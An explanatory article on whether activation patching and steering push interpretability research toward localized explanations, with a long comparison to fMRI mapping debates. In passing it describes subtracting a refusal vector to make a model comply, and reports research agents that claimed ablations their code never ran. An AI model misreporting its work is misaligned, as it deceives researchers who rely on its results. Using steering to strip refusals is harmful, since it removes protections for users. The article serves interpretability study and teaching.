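# Do convenient intervention tools steer which hypotheses interpretability research tests?

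## What are activation patching and steering, and what is the worry about them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights, and they come with no explanation of what each one does. But researchers can record every intermediate number the network computes, and they can overwrite any of these numbers while it runs.

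Activation patching and steering are now standard ways of changing a network's internal activity. Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity recorded on a different input. Steering pushes the output in some direction by adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activity. Both take a few lines of code. Some researchers suspect that this ease draws the field toward explanations that place a behaviour in a few separable parts, and away from explanations that involve spread-out or redundant mechanisms or the network's history.

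### What a language model computes

Most of this research is on transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns each token a starting vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

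Attention heads and MLPs each add their output to the vector they receive. This running sum, called the residual stream, is what later layers read. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling. The network uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter for the prediction. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable, since e³ is roughly 20.

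A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. A component is any part that an experimenter can change separately, such as an attention head, a layer or a single neuron. The running sum makes such changes simple, because an experimenter can replace one head's term and let the later layers recompute. It also gives the experimenter a ready-made list of parts to try. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

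### Why researchers stopped only reading activations

In the late 2010s the usual tool was the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe doesn't change the network. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Jesse Vig and colleagues raised this objection in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), arguing that a representation may hold some information by coincidence.

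In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested the objection on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words in a sentence. They trained a probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no new probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes could read fine-grained part of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Probes could also identify where phrases begin and end, with 85% and 83% accuracy, but deleting that information raised word prediction accuracy by a fraction of a point. When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, the same deletions lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so BERT perhaps made slight use of the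 information there. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not track a property's importance to word prediction.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) think such weaknesses probably pushed researchers toward intervention methods. They date the wider adoption of these methods to 2020, when Vig and colleagues published a way to score individual neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on the output.

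The oldest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to a random value. Zero is a poor choice if later layers rely on the component's usual activation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zeros in *Interpretability in the Wild* and switched to averages. Ablation can also remove too much information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a network that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation may destroy all three. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

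### One patch, worked through

Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Changing the later "John" to "Mary" gives a second prompt, where the right continuation is "John". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activations. They then run the second prompt, but overwrite one attention head's output at the last word with that head's saved output from the first prompt. Every later layer then computes with the replacement in place.

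The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt (John gives) | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| Second prompt (Mary gives) | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Second prompt, one head patched from the first | 13.0 | 14.2 | −1.2 |

The two unpatched runs are 6.0 apart. The patch moves the difference from −3.0 to −1.2, a shift of 1.8, so this one head restores 1.8 / 6.0 = 0.30 of the behaviour. The experimenter then does the same for the other 143 heads to get a fraction for each. Wang and colleagues measured a real average difference of 3.56 on their sentences in GPT-2 small, and the model put the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

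The figure of 0.30 reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Both contain the same two names in the same order, so a head that just establishes that some name should come next would score zero, even if the task depends on it. The figure is also not a share of a whole, because components interact and the fractions for all the heads need not add up to one. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference between the names' scores can also improve when a patch simply damages the network, because flattening its guesses lowers the wrong name's score.

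Copying from the first prompt into the second tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back, while copying the other way tests whether the network needs that component to keep the behaviour. The two tests can give different answers, particularly when another component can do the same job.

### Steering

Patching inserts an activation that the network produced on another input, whereas steering adds a vector that the experimenter builds. A common way to build one is to collect activations on requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, then subtract the average for the answered requests from the average for the refused ones. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the vector, the steered activation is h + αv, where the experimenter chooses the strength α. Adding this refusal vector makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model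 more likely to comply.

Barez and colleagues count a steering effect as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but not as an explanation, because the added vector may disturb several things at once or affect the output by a route the network does not normally use.

### Localized and distributed explanations

A circuit is a small set of connected components that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed for the John and Mary task is an example of a localized explanation, which assigns a behaviour to a few separable components or directions. It has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already occurred, others use that signal to shift attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit uses 1.1% of the available combinations of head and word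 position. It passed several checks that Wang and colleagues devised, but not the hardest ones.

The same paper contains some evidence for the other kind of explanation, a distributed one, in which a behaviour depends on many parts jointly and no small set of them accounts for it. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, and only the loss of the first layer's MLP did much harm. When they knocked out all the later MLPs together, the network could no longer do the task. This is what one would expect if the later MLPs share the work, but the evidence is weak, because removing eleven of a network's twelve MLPs might ruin almost anything it does. Wang and colleagues left the matter for later research and confined their main experiments to attention heads, so their circuit describes only the heads' part in a task that also needs the MLPs.

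### The worry

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) state the worry most broadly in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They argue that interpretability has no settled view of its large questions, or of what it would mean to understand a model mechanistically, and that this raises the risk of researchers choosing questions based on available technology and rules of thumb. They also complain that many studies treat an explanation as finished once ablation or patching has located a component with a causal effect, even if nobody can say what operation the component performs. They propose specifying the capacity to be explained and a candidate algorithm, then using those to guide the search for parts. Their position paper argues from examples and does not count how many studies fit the description.

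Vilas and colleagues describe the danger of technology choosing the questions with a phrase borrowed from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Hooker (2020) uses "the hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost in this way is neural networks. Most of the algorithms they needed existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. In the 2000s researchers found that graphics chips, made for video games, did this well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. Software also gave some ideas an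 advantage. The languages LISP and Prolog were good at expressing logical rules, and Hooker doubts that this can be separated from the long dominance of rule-based AI.

Hooker admits that the counterfactual is hard to establish, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. The same difficulty applies to interpretability. The analogy is also loose, because the machines of the 1980s could hardly run deep networks at all, whereas researchers today can patch fifty components together. If there is a lottery in interpretability, it works through habit and how much work each kind of experiment takes.

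People who voice the worry tend to run together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- Selection: the tools influence which hypotheses researchers choose to test.
- Measurement: a tool's output looks local even where the mechanism is not.
- Inheritance: early local findings set the targets of later studies.

Selection is a claim about researchers' choices, so their stated reasons are some evidence. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it admits an interpretable algorithm. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the John and Mary sentences again, partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this habit "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. These examples make it fairly clear that convenience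 affects the choice of task, but they don't tie the effect to patching or steering in particular, since a one-token answer is just as convenient for testing a probe. Better evidence would compare what researchers tested before and after a tool became easy to use, with other pressures held steady. Those pressures are real. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, also think the field neglects explanations that appeal to how training produced a behaviour, but they blame companies' production needs and anxieties about advanced AI.

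The measurement claim is the easiest to test directly. Researchers can build a network whose mechanism is distributed by design, apply the tool and see whether it identifies a small set of parts. They can also apply it to a null model, which lacks the mechanism altogether, such as a network with random weights. Even without such tests, there are grounds for suspicion. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can hold the same information in many places, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small piece of the mechanism. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that methods which force a sparse description risk missing distributed parts of a genuine mechanism. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead see a tendency among researchers to assume that a phenomenon is organized at whatever level the method gave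 promising results. If they are right, the error lies in how people read the map of fractions, which may itself be accurate.

Evidence of inheritance would lie in what later studies copy and whether they keep copying it after contrary results. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the existing literature on its task as an additional reason for choosing it. Vilas and colleagues observe that researchers often take their level of analysis from previous studies without defending it. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training. But there is also a good reason to reuse a task, since results on a shared task are easier to compare. The field has also dropped an early target at least once. Many researchers turned from neurons to directions in activation space after learning that single neurons often respond to several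 unrelated concepts. This changed what their explanations were about, although an explanation that rests on one direction is still localized.

Defenders of the tools reply that researchers adopted interventions because probes could not show what a network uses, not because interventions were convenient. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) add in *Causal Abstraction* that experimenters can measure and change a network's variables with perfect precision, unlike those of a brain or an economy, so further experiments can refute a false claim about the network's structure.

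## Why are these interventions cheap, and which experiments remain expensive?

A neural network runs as an ordinary program, so an experimenter can attach code to almost any step. PyTorch, the framework in which researchers write most language models, supports this with hooks, which are small functions that run whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its computation. A hook receives that part's output and can either save it or replace it with different numbers, which the rest of the network then uses. To patch an attention head, an experimenter uses one hook to save the head's output on the first prompt and another to substitute it on the second.

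### Libraries, hosted models and courses

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library for such experiments, after leaving Anthropic. On its project page, he recalls being frustrated that open-source software helped people use and train models but offered very little for looking inside them. He adds that many important problems need only a small model and an online notebook. The library gives the parts of different models uniform names, so code for one model mostly works on another. Its maintainers used to rewrite every new model design inside the library, and support fell behind the field. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead attaches hooks to each model's original code. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), this version covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models, while version 2.0 started with roughly two dozen model families. depscope's *transformer-lens* package listing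 showed 19,350 downloads a week in May 2026, though such counts usually include automated installations.

A second library, nnsight, reached version 0.8.4 in November 2026 and works with any PyTorch model. In NNsight's quick-start example, a single line sets a layer's whole output to zero. With one extra setting, researchers can run the same experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service for those who can't run large models themselves. The US National Science Foundation supports NDIF through a $9 million award to Northeastern University, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. The largest language model on the front page of NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* has 405 billion weights, and NDIF lists 32 papers that used the service.

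A third library, pyvene, comes from Stanford NLP, which released version 0.1.8 on PyPI, the Python package index, in May 2025. The library is designed to intervene at several locations, in parallel or in sequence, so researchers can use existing software to change more than one component at a time.

Courses teach patching as a routine step. Northeastern University's *Week 5*, part of a course on the mechanics of neural networks, requires students to use patching to find where their project's concept "is computed". They then train probes on the layers and positions they found. A class exercise on puns is titled "Where Is Humor Localized?", a question that presupposes humour has a location. But the same lesson teaches that some information is more distributed than the rest, and the course returns to validation in week 10. TransformerLens has a demonstration that uses the John and Mary task,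 with code that readers can copy into projects on other tasks. Newer teaching material is broader. *New ARENA material* announces exercises for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research, that take a day or two each and cover probes, attribution graphs and models that misbehave after narrow training.

### Counting forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. Patching needs one forward pass per site. A site is a component, either at every word position or at a particular one. Testing all the heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 144 passes, plus two unpatched runs. Finer detail requires many more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron sites in *AtP* for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model.

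Attribution patching avoids most of this work by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which the output score would change if an activation changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every activation at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this approximation:

effect of the patch ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · g₂

Here a₁ is the site's activation on the first prompt, a₂ is its activation on the second, and g₂ is the gradient on the second prompt. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a head's output is (1.0, 3.0) on the first prompt and (0.5, 1.0) on the second, and the gradient is (0.4, 0.8). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.8.

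Two forward passes give a₁ and a₂ for every site, and one backward pass gives g₂. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole estimate takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the important heads.

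The formula assumes that the score changes linearly as the activation moves from a₂ to a₁. Nanda found this a decent approximation for small pieces, such as one head's output, and a bad one for the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues studied cases in which it misses a component that matters. One cause is saturated attention, where a head gives nearly all its weight to one token. A slight change to the vectors that determine the weights then barely changes them, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might move the attention elsewhere. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for later steps. This adds less than two forward passes of compute for all sites together.

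AtP\* also deals with cancellation. A component can raise the score directly and lower it through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can bring the estimated total close to zero. In one of the cases that Kramár and colleagues corrected, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total, so an error of less than a tenth in the indirect effect could have reduced the estimate to zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. For GPT-2 small this means 12 more backward passes. On Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, both changes reduced the number of misses, and in the paper's plotted example for attention components, the correction for saturated attention accounted for most of the improvement.

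Kramár and colleagues still recommend running real patches on the highest-ranked sites to remove false positives. To check for sites the ranking missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining sites and calculate how large an undetected effect could be.

Finding a steering vector also takes little compute, since the vector is usually just the difference between two average activations. With 100 requests that a model refuses and 100 that it answers, 200 forward passes yield a candidate vector for every layer. Testing the candidates takes more work, because trying 12 layers at five strengths on 50 new requests means generating 3,000 answers, and somebody has to score them.

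### Testing parts together

A researcher who suspects that several heads share a function has to patch them at the same time. A model with 144 heads has 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs and 144 × 143 × 142 / 6 = 487,344 triples. The times below assume 100 forward passes per second and one pair of prompts.

| Heads patched together | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 1.7 minutes |
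| 3 | 487,344 | 81 minutes |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 2 days |
| 5 | 481,008,528 | 56 days |

Using a hundred pairs of prompts would multiply each running time by a hundred. Testing heads one at a time would still take under three minutes, but testing all the triples would take almost six days. GPT-2 XL has 719,400 pairs of heads and about 287 million triples, and testing word positions separately would require even more experiments.

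Still, joint testing is often easier than the table suggests. Anyone with one GPU can test every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, so limited compute is hardly a reason to leave pairs out of a study of that model. Patching a group of heads together takes the same compute as patching one head, so a researcher who already has a particular group of fifty in mind can test it in one forward pass. A search through many combinations is needed only when nobody knows which group to try.

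To shorten that search, Northeastern teaches testing whole layers first, then the heads within the important ones. This saves many runs, but it discards any layer whose work other layers can also do. Attribution patching doesn't help much either, because its estimate for patching two heads in the same layer is the sum of their separate estimates, which leaves out any interaction between them. Nanda says the method is badly suited to studying how several activations work together. It reduced the compute needed to search single sites by a factor of thousands but hardly changed the compute needed to search combinations. Kramár and colleagues test random subsets of sites jointly, which takes little compute, but a large effect from a subset of hundreds of sites does not reveal which of them depend on each other.

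### What other hypotheses cost to test

An experiment requires computing, researchers' time, and access to the right models. The balance among these differs a great deal depending on which alternative to a localized explanation the experiment tests.

Testing whether a circuit is partly an accident of the random numbers from which training started requires training the same network several times with different random seeds. Each training step needs a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass on the same text. Training a small model on 10 billion tokens therefore takes as much computation as forward passes on 30 billion tokens. Patching all 144 heads, one at a time, on a 20-token prompt takes forward passes on 2,880 tokens. One training run thus uses as much computation as about ten million such sweeps, and five seeds use as much as about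 fifty million. If the training code exists, the researcher's own time may be modest. Some developers have released models trained from several seeds, which removes the need for this computation, but only for the sizes and training data they chose.

Testing a hypothesis about how a mechanism developed requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Running interventions on them takes little compute. Each model in the Pythia family comes with 154 public checkpoints, and Pythia-160M has 144 heads, like GPT-2 small. Sweeping all the heads at every checkpoint takes 22,176 forward passes, or under four minutes at the speed assumed above, although downloading and loading the checkpoints would take longer. Access is the harder constraint, because if nobody saved checkpoints for the model in question, the only way to get them is to train it again. To test whether particular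 training data produced the mechanism, the researcher usually has to retrain the model without those data.

Searching for curved structure requires more thought than compute. Subtracting one average from another always gives a straight direction, whatever shape the activations have, so a researcher needs averages at many values of some quantity to see a curve. With 100 values and 100 prompts for each, that is 10,000 forward passes, slightly fewer than the number of pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small. But the researcher must first guess which quantity to vary, and then work out whether the network uses the shape. An October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* did find geometric structure behind a model's ability to do a counting task, but there is no standard recipe that a newcomer could copy in an afternoon.

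Detailed behavioural study has the fewest access problems, since it works on closed commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. It also needs no special software. The slow parts are designing prompts that separate rival explanations and scoring the answers. A person who spends one minute on each of 1,000 free-form answers needs about 17 hours to score them. A logit difference takes no time to score, which is partly why patching is so quick.

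### What became cheaper in 2025 and 2026

Access to large open models has improved. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al.) found that most interpretability research used models far less capable than the best available, and attributed this to engineering work as well as computing costs. On a researcher's own cluster, the time to load a model grows almost in proportion to its size, whereas a hosted service can keep it loaded. In autumn 2025, NDIF (2025) recruited researchers for a pilot that let them load additional models, and specifically sought people interested in checkpoints. The service now offers both additional models and checkpoints on demand. This makes hypotheses about how a model developed during training easier to test where checkpoints exist, but it doesn't help with closed models or cover the cost of retraining.

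AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, may have a larger effect on how much time researchers spend. NNsight supplies ready-made instructions for two of them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments run entirely in software, toolkits exist, and an ablation can test many of the claims. This applies most directly to experiments that were already easy to run.

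The agents that researchers have built so far tend to start from a circuit someone has already located. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave theirs ready-made functions for ablation and patching and had it examine one component at a time. They tested it on 84 small transformers with known circuits. Of the four underlying models, the best at categorizing components was right on 79% of them, and the best at describing whole tasks was right on 83%. Written descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but then failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed. The share of code runs that finished without an error ranged from 52% to 93%, and newer models would probably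 do better.

Agents don't have to favour localized explanations, though. In a further test on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, one of the models also explained components that were causally redundant. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents searched for features by grouping similar activations, without starting from a located circuit. Agents can also write the loop that patches every pair of heads, or draft and score a thousand behavioural prompts. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability agents can work from behaviour alone, and that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped them. If other internal tools also don't clearly help, agents could save more work in behavioural studies than in patching.

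Checking the agents' work uses up some of the time they save. The summary of *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that reported ablations their code never ran. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent patching and other standard tools and asked it to explain the components of six published circuits. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, yet matched the published explanations only about as well as a system that interpreted one fixed batch of results in a single pass. The underlying model also showed signs of having memorised at least one circuit, so its agreement with the published explanations is weak evidence that the experiments led it to the answer.

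## Did brain imaging make the brain look more localized than it is?

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute over functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The technique dates from the early 1990s and produces the familiar pictures of a grey brain with a few coloured spots. Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues (2014), in *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, found about as many fMRI studies from 2009 to 2012 as from the previous 17 years. Most of this research tried to locate some mental function in the brain. Critics suspect that the spots are few more because of the method than because of how the brain works.

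The comparison with interpretability is limited because fMRI only records activity, so, like a probe, it can't show that a task depends on the activity it detects. Still, researchers who scan brains and those who patch attention heads both tend to test many small parts separately and report the few that stand out.

### How a scan becomes a map

When neurons in part of the brain become more active, extra blood flows there over the next few seconds. Oxygen-rich blood has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and an fMRI scanner detects this difference. fMRI therefore measures neural activity indirectly and with a delay. At each time point, the scanner records one number for each voxel, a small cube of brain typically 3 millimetres wide. A whole brain has roughly 50,000 voxels.

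In a simple experiment, people alternate between two conditions, such as listening to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Stelzer and colleagues describe the usual analysis. Researchers correct for head movement, warp every brain to fit a common template, and blur the images so that each voxel includes some of its neighbours' signal. For each voxel, they estimate the response in both conditions, subtract one from the other, and test whether the difference is larger than expected by chance. They then colour the voxels that pass a threshold and leave the others blank.

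The threshold has to be strict because, with 50,000 tests, many voxels could pass a looser one by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false positive in the whole brain at 5%, each voxel must pass at 0.05 / 50,000, or one in a million. Its measured difference must then be at least about 4.75 times the standard error, the typical size of the measurement error.

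Suppose every voxel in a brain responds to a task, 1,000 with a signal change of 1% and the other 49,000 with a change of 0.1%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of the threshold.

| | Ordinary experiment | 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Strong voxels coloured, out of 1,000 | about 600 | 1,000 |
| Weak voxels coloured, out of 49,000 | 0 or 1 | about 29,000 |

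A typical fMRI experiment produces a map with one or a few bright patches, even though the whole brain took part. A blank voxel means only that the experiment couldn't distinguish its response from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much scanning. Stelzer and colleagues consider the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons far too conservative for fMRI. Researchers usually choose milder corrections, but these still remove the weak responses first.

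Blurring distorts the map in a different way. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that if the blur is two voxels wide, more than 90% of a voxel's final signal comes from its neighbours. This can erase a small isolated activation, or merge two separate activations into one that peaks where there was no activation. Researchers adopted blurring for practical reasons, when positron emission tomography, a coarser technique, was the only way to image human brain function.

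### What nine hours of scanning per person revealed

Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012) tested how much of the usual sparseness comes from noise. They scanned three people while each did a simple visual task, deciding whether characters on a screen were letters or numbers. Over ten visits, each person completed 100 scans and 500 repetitions of the task, producing about nine hours of data. After combining all the scans, they found signal changes in step with the task in over 95% of the brain.

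The conference abstract *What is the ultimate sensitivity of fMRI* compares the experiment with ordinary practice. With five scans per person, roughly what a regular study collects, and a standard model of the response, 16% of voxels passed the threshold. With all 100 scans and a more flexible model, 95% did. The standard model assumes that the signal rises when the task starts, stays up, and falls when the task ends, while the flexible model allows a response of any shape. The increase therefore reflects both the extra data and the more flexible model. In a later summary, Gonzalez Castillo and Bandettini estimate that only a fifth to a third of the voxels that follow the task may respond in the standard shape.

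The widespread responses also varied greatly. When Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues grouped voxels by the shape of their response, the groups were symmetrical across the two halves of the brain and similar in all three people. Participants answered with the right hand, and the left motor cortex, which controls that hand, showed a sustained rise while the right motor cortex showed a sustained fall. Random noise would not produce these patterns, but they also mean that a brain can be active nearly everywhere and still have regions that do different things.

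A French team led by Benjamin Thyreau got more data by scanning more people, 1,326 instead of three. They too found activity across nearly the whole brain when people watched videos of faces. In *Does Brain Scanning Show Just the Tip of the Iceberg?* (2012), the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic collected colleagues' objections to both studies. Some thought that with so much data, the researchers were detecting effects too small to matter. Others suspected that the weak signals came from heartbeat, head movement or blinks.

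Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues removed physiological noise and fluctuations that tracked head movement. This answers part of the objection, but it is less convincing against a bodily change that happens every time the task begins. If people's hearts speed up slightly at each new block of letters, blood flow could change across the whole brain in time with the task, and it would be hard to remove this change without also removing real responses.

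The group's 2015 follow-up, whose abstract is on the NIMH Data Archive's *View Cohort* page, varied task difficulty between participants and used a stronger scanner that locates signals more precisely. In the hardest task, about 86% of grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the neurons' cell bodies, became significantly active. Harder tasks activated more of the brain, and the active area largely followed the outline of the grey matter. The most common response was a sustained fall in signal, which a test for increases alone would miss. Head movement does not easily explain these results, because it mostly affects the boundaries between tissues. Heart rate or arousal could explain them more easily, since grey matter has a richer blood supply than white matter and harder tasks may be more stimulating.

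*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (Schilling, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the finding to other tasks. Fifteen participants watched a flashing checkerboard, had a palm brushed, or tapped their fingers, in 30-second blocks with 30 seconds between them. Because each cycle lasted one minute, the researchers looked for a one-minute rhythm in each region's average signal and compared its strength with that in scans of people at rest. Most regions showed the rhythm in every task, but it was strongest in the regions that textbooks associate with each task.

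Schilling and colleagues also found the rhythm in most of the white matter, which consists mainly of the fibres that connect regions. This could mean that even simple tasks involve communication across the whole brain. But researchers still dispute what blood signals in white matter reflect, and the team acknowledges that some form of coupling between blood vessels might spread the signal. The team also averaged the signal over whole regions, so a region could show the rhythm when only part of it responded.

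Together, these experiments are strong evidence that ordinary fMRI maps understate how much of the brain changes its activity in step with a task, but they don't show that the task needs all of those areas.

### The dead salmon and Broca's area

Two other well-known criticisms of brain imaging concern false conclusions rather than missed signals. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, first presented as a conference poster in 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, asked it to judge what emotion each person felt, and compared its signal during the photographs with its signal during rest.

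They first set a false-positive threshold of one in a thousand for each voxel and counted only clusters of at least three active voxels. The map showed one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. They then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. Neither left any active voxels, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

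A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass a one-in-a-thousand threshold by chance alone. Bennett and colleagues point out that every major software package already included a correction for this, but 67 of the 260 fMRI studies they checked in the journal *NeuroImage* for 2008 had not used it. The salmon served as a null model because a dead fish cannot read emotions. Interpretability researchers have since borrowed the idea for neural networks.

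The error in the salmon study was statistical, and a stricter threshold can correct it. But a stricter threshold removes weak true responses as well as false spots, so a field that adopts one will publish sparser maps.

Reverse inference is a conceptual error, so better statistics don't fix it. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) describes how a researcher finds a region active during a new task and concludes that the task uses a certain mental process, because earlier studies found the same region active when people used that process. In one study, people punished partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Their dorsal striatum became active, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. The activation may be real, but the conclusion is doubtful if the striatum also becomes active for other reasons.

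Poldrack calculated how strong such an inference is for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks link to language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from published studies.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The area was active about 2.3 times as often in language comparisons as in others. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a new task does or doesn't involve language. After seeing activity in Broca's area, the probability of language rises to:

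0.5 × 0.191 / (0.5 × 0.191 + 0.5 × 0.085) ≈ 0.69

If the researcher had started at 20%, the same activity would raise the probability to only about 36%. By the usual convention, a factor of 2.3 is weak evidence.

These figures depend on the size of the region, which Poldrack set as a cube 20 millimetres wide. With a 4-millimetre cube the factor rose to 4.5, and with a 40-millimetre cube it fell to 1.7. The inference improved when he located the activity more precisely, so his result is not an argument against localization itself. He also suggests that a network of several regions might identify a process better than any single region. One weakness of his estimate is that the database sorts experiments into broad categories such as "language" or "attention", which may not match the processes that the brain separates.

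Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. If they find that an attention head matters in a new task and assume it is doing the same job it did in an earlier circuit, they are relying on a reverse inference. The more other jobs the head does, the weaker that inference is.

### How one study's regions become the next study's targets

*The tip of the iceberg* (Noble, Curtiss and colleagues, 2024) argues that such habits made localizationism, the view that mental functions map onto distinct brain areas, look better supported than it was. For much of the 20th century computers were slow, and testing each voxel separately took far less computation than modelling many voxels together. The results were also easy to interpret. Researchers used these methods to pick out regions, and later researchers studied those regions with the same kind of method. On this account, each round added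 to the apparent support for localizationism.

They present the alternative through three contrasts, which they take from the philosopher Joseph McCaffrey:

- Specialization or reuse: a brain area does one job, or the same area contributes to several.
- Localization or degeneracy: a function has one home, or different systems can each support it. Some people regain language after damage to the tissue that served it, for example.
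- Intrinsic or context-dependent function: what an area does is fixed, or it changes with the situation and with the state of the network around it.

Degeneracy is the brain's closest counterpart to redundancy in a neural network, and it creates the same difficulty for anyone who studies one part at a time.

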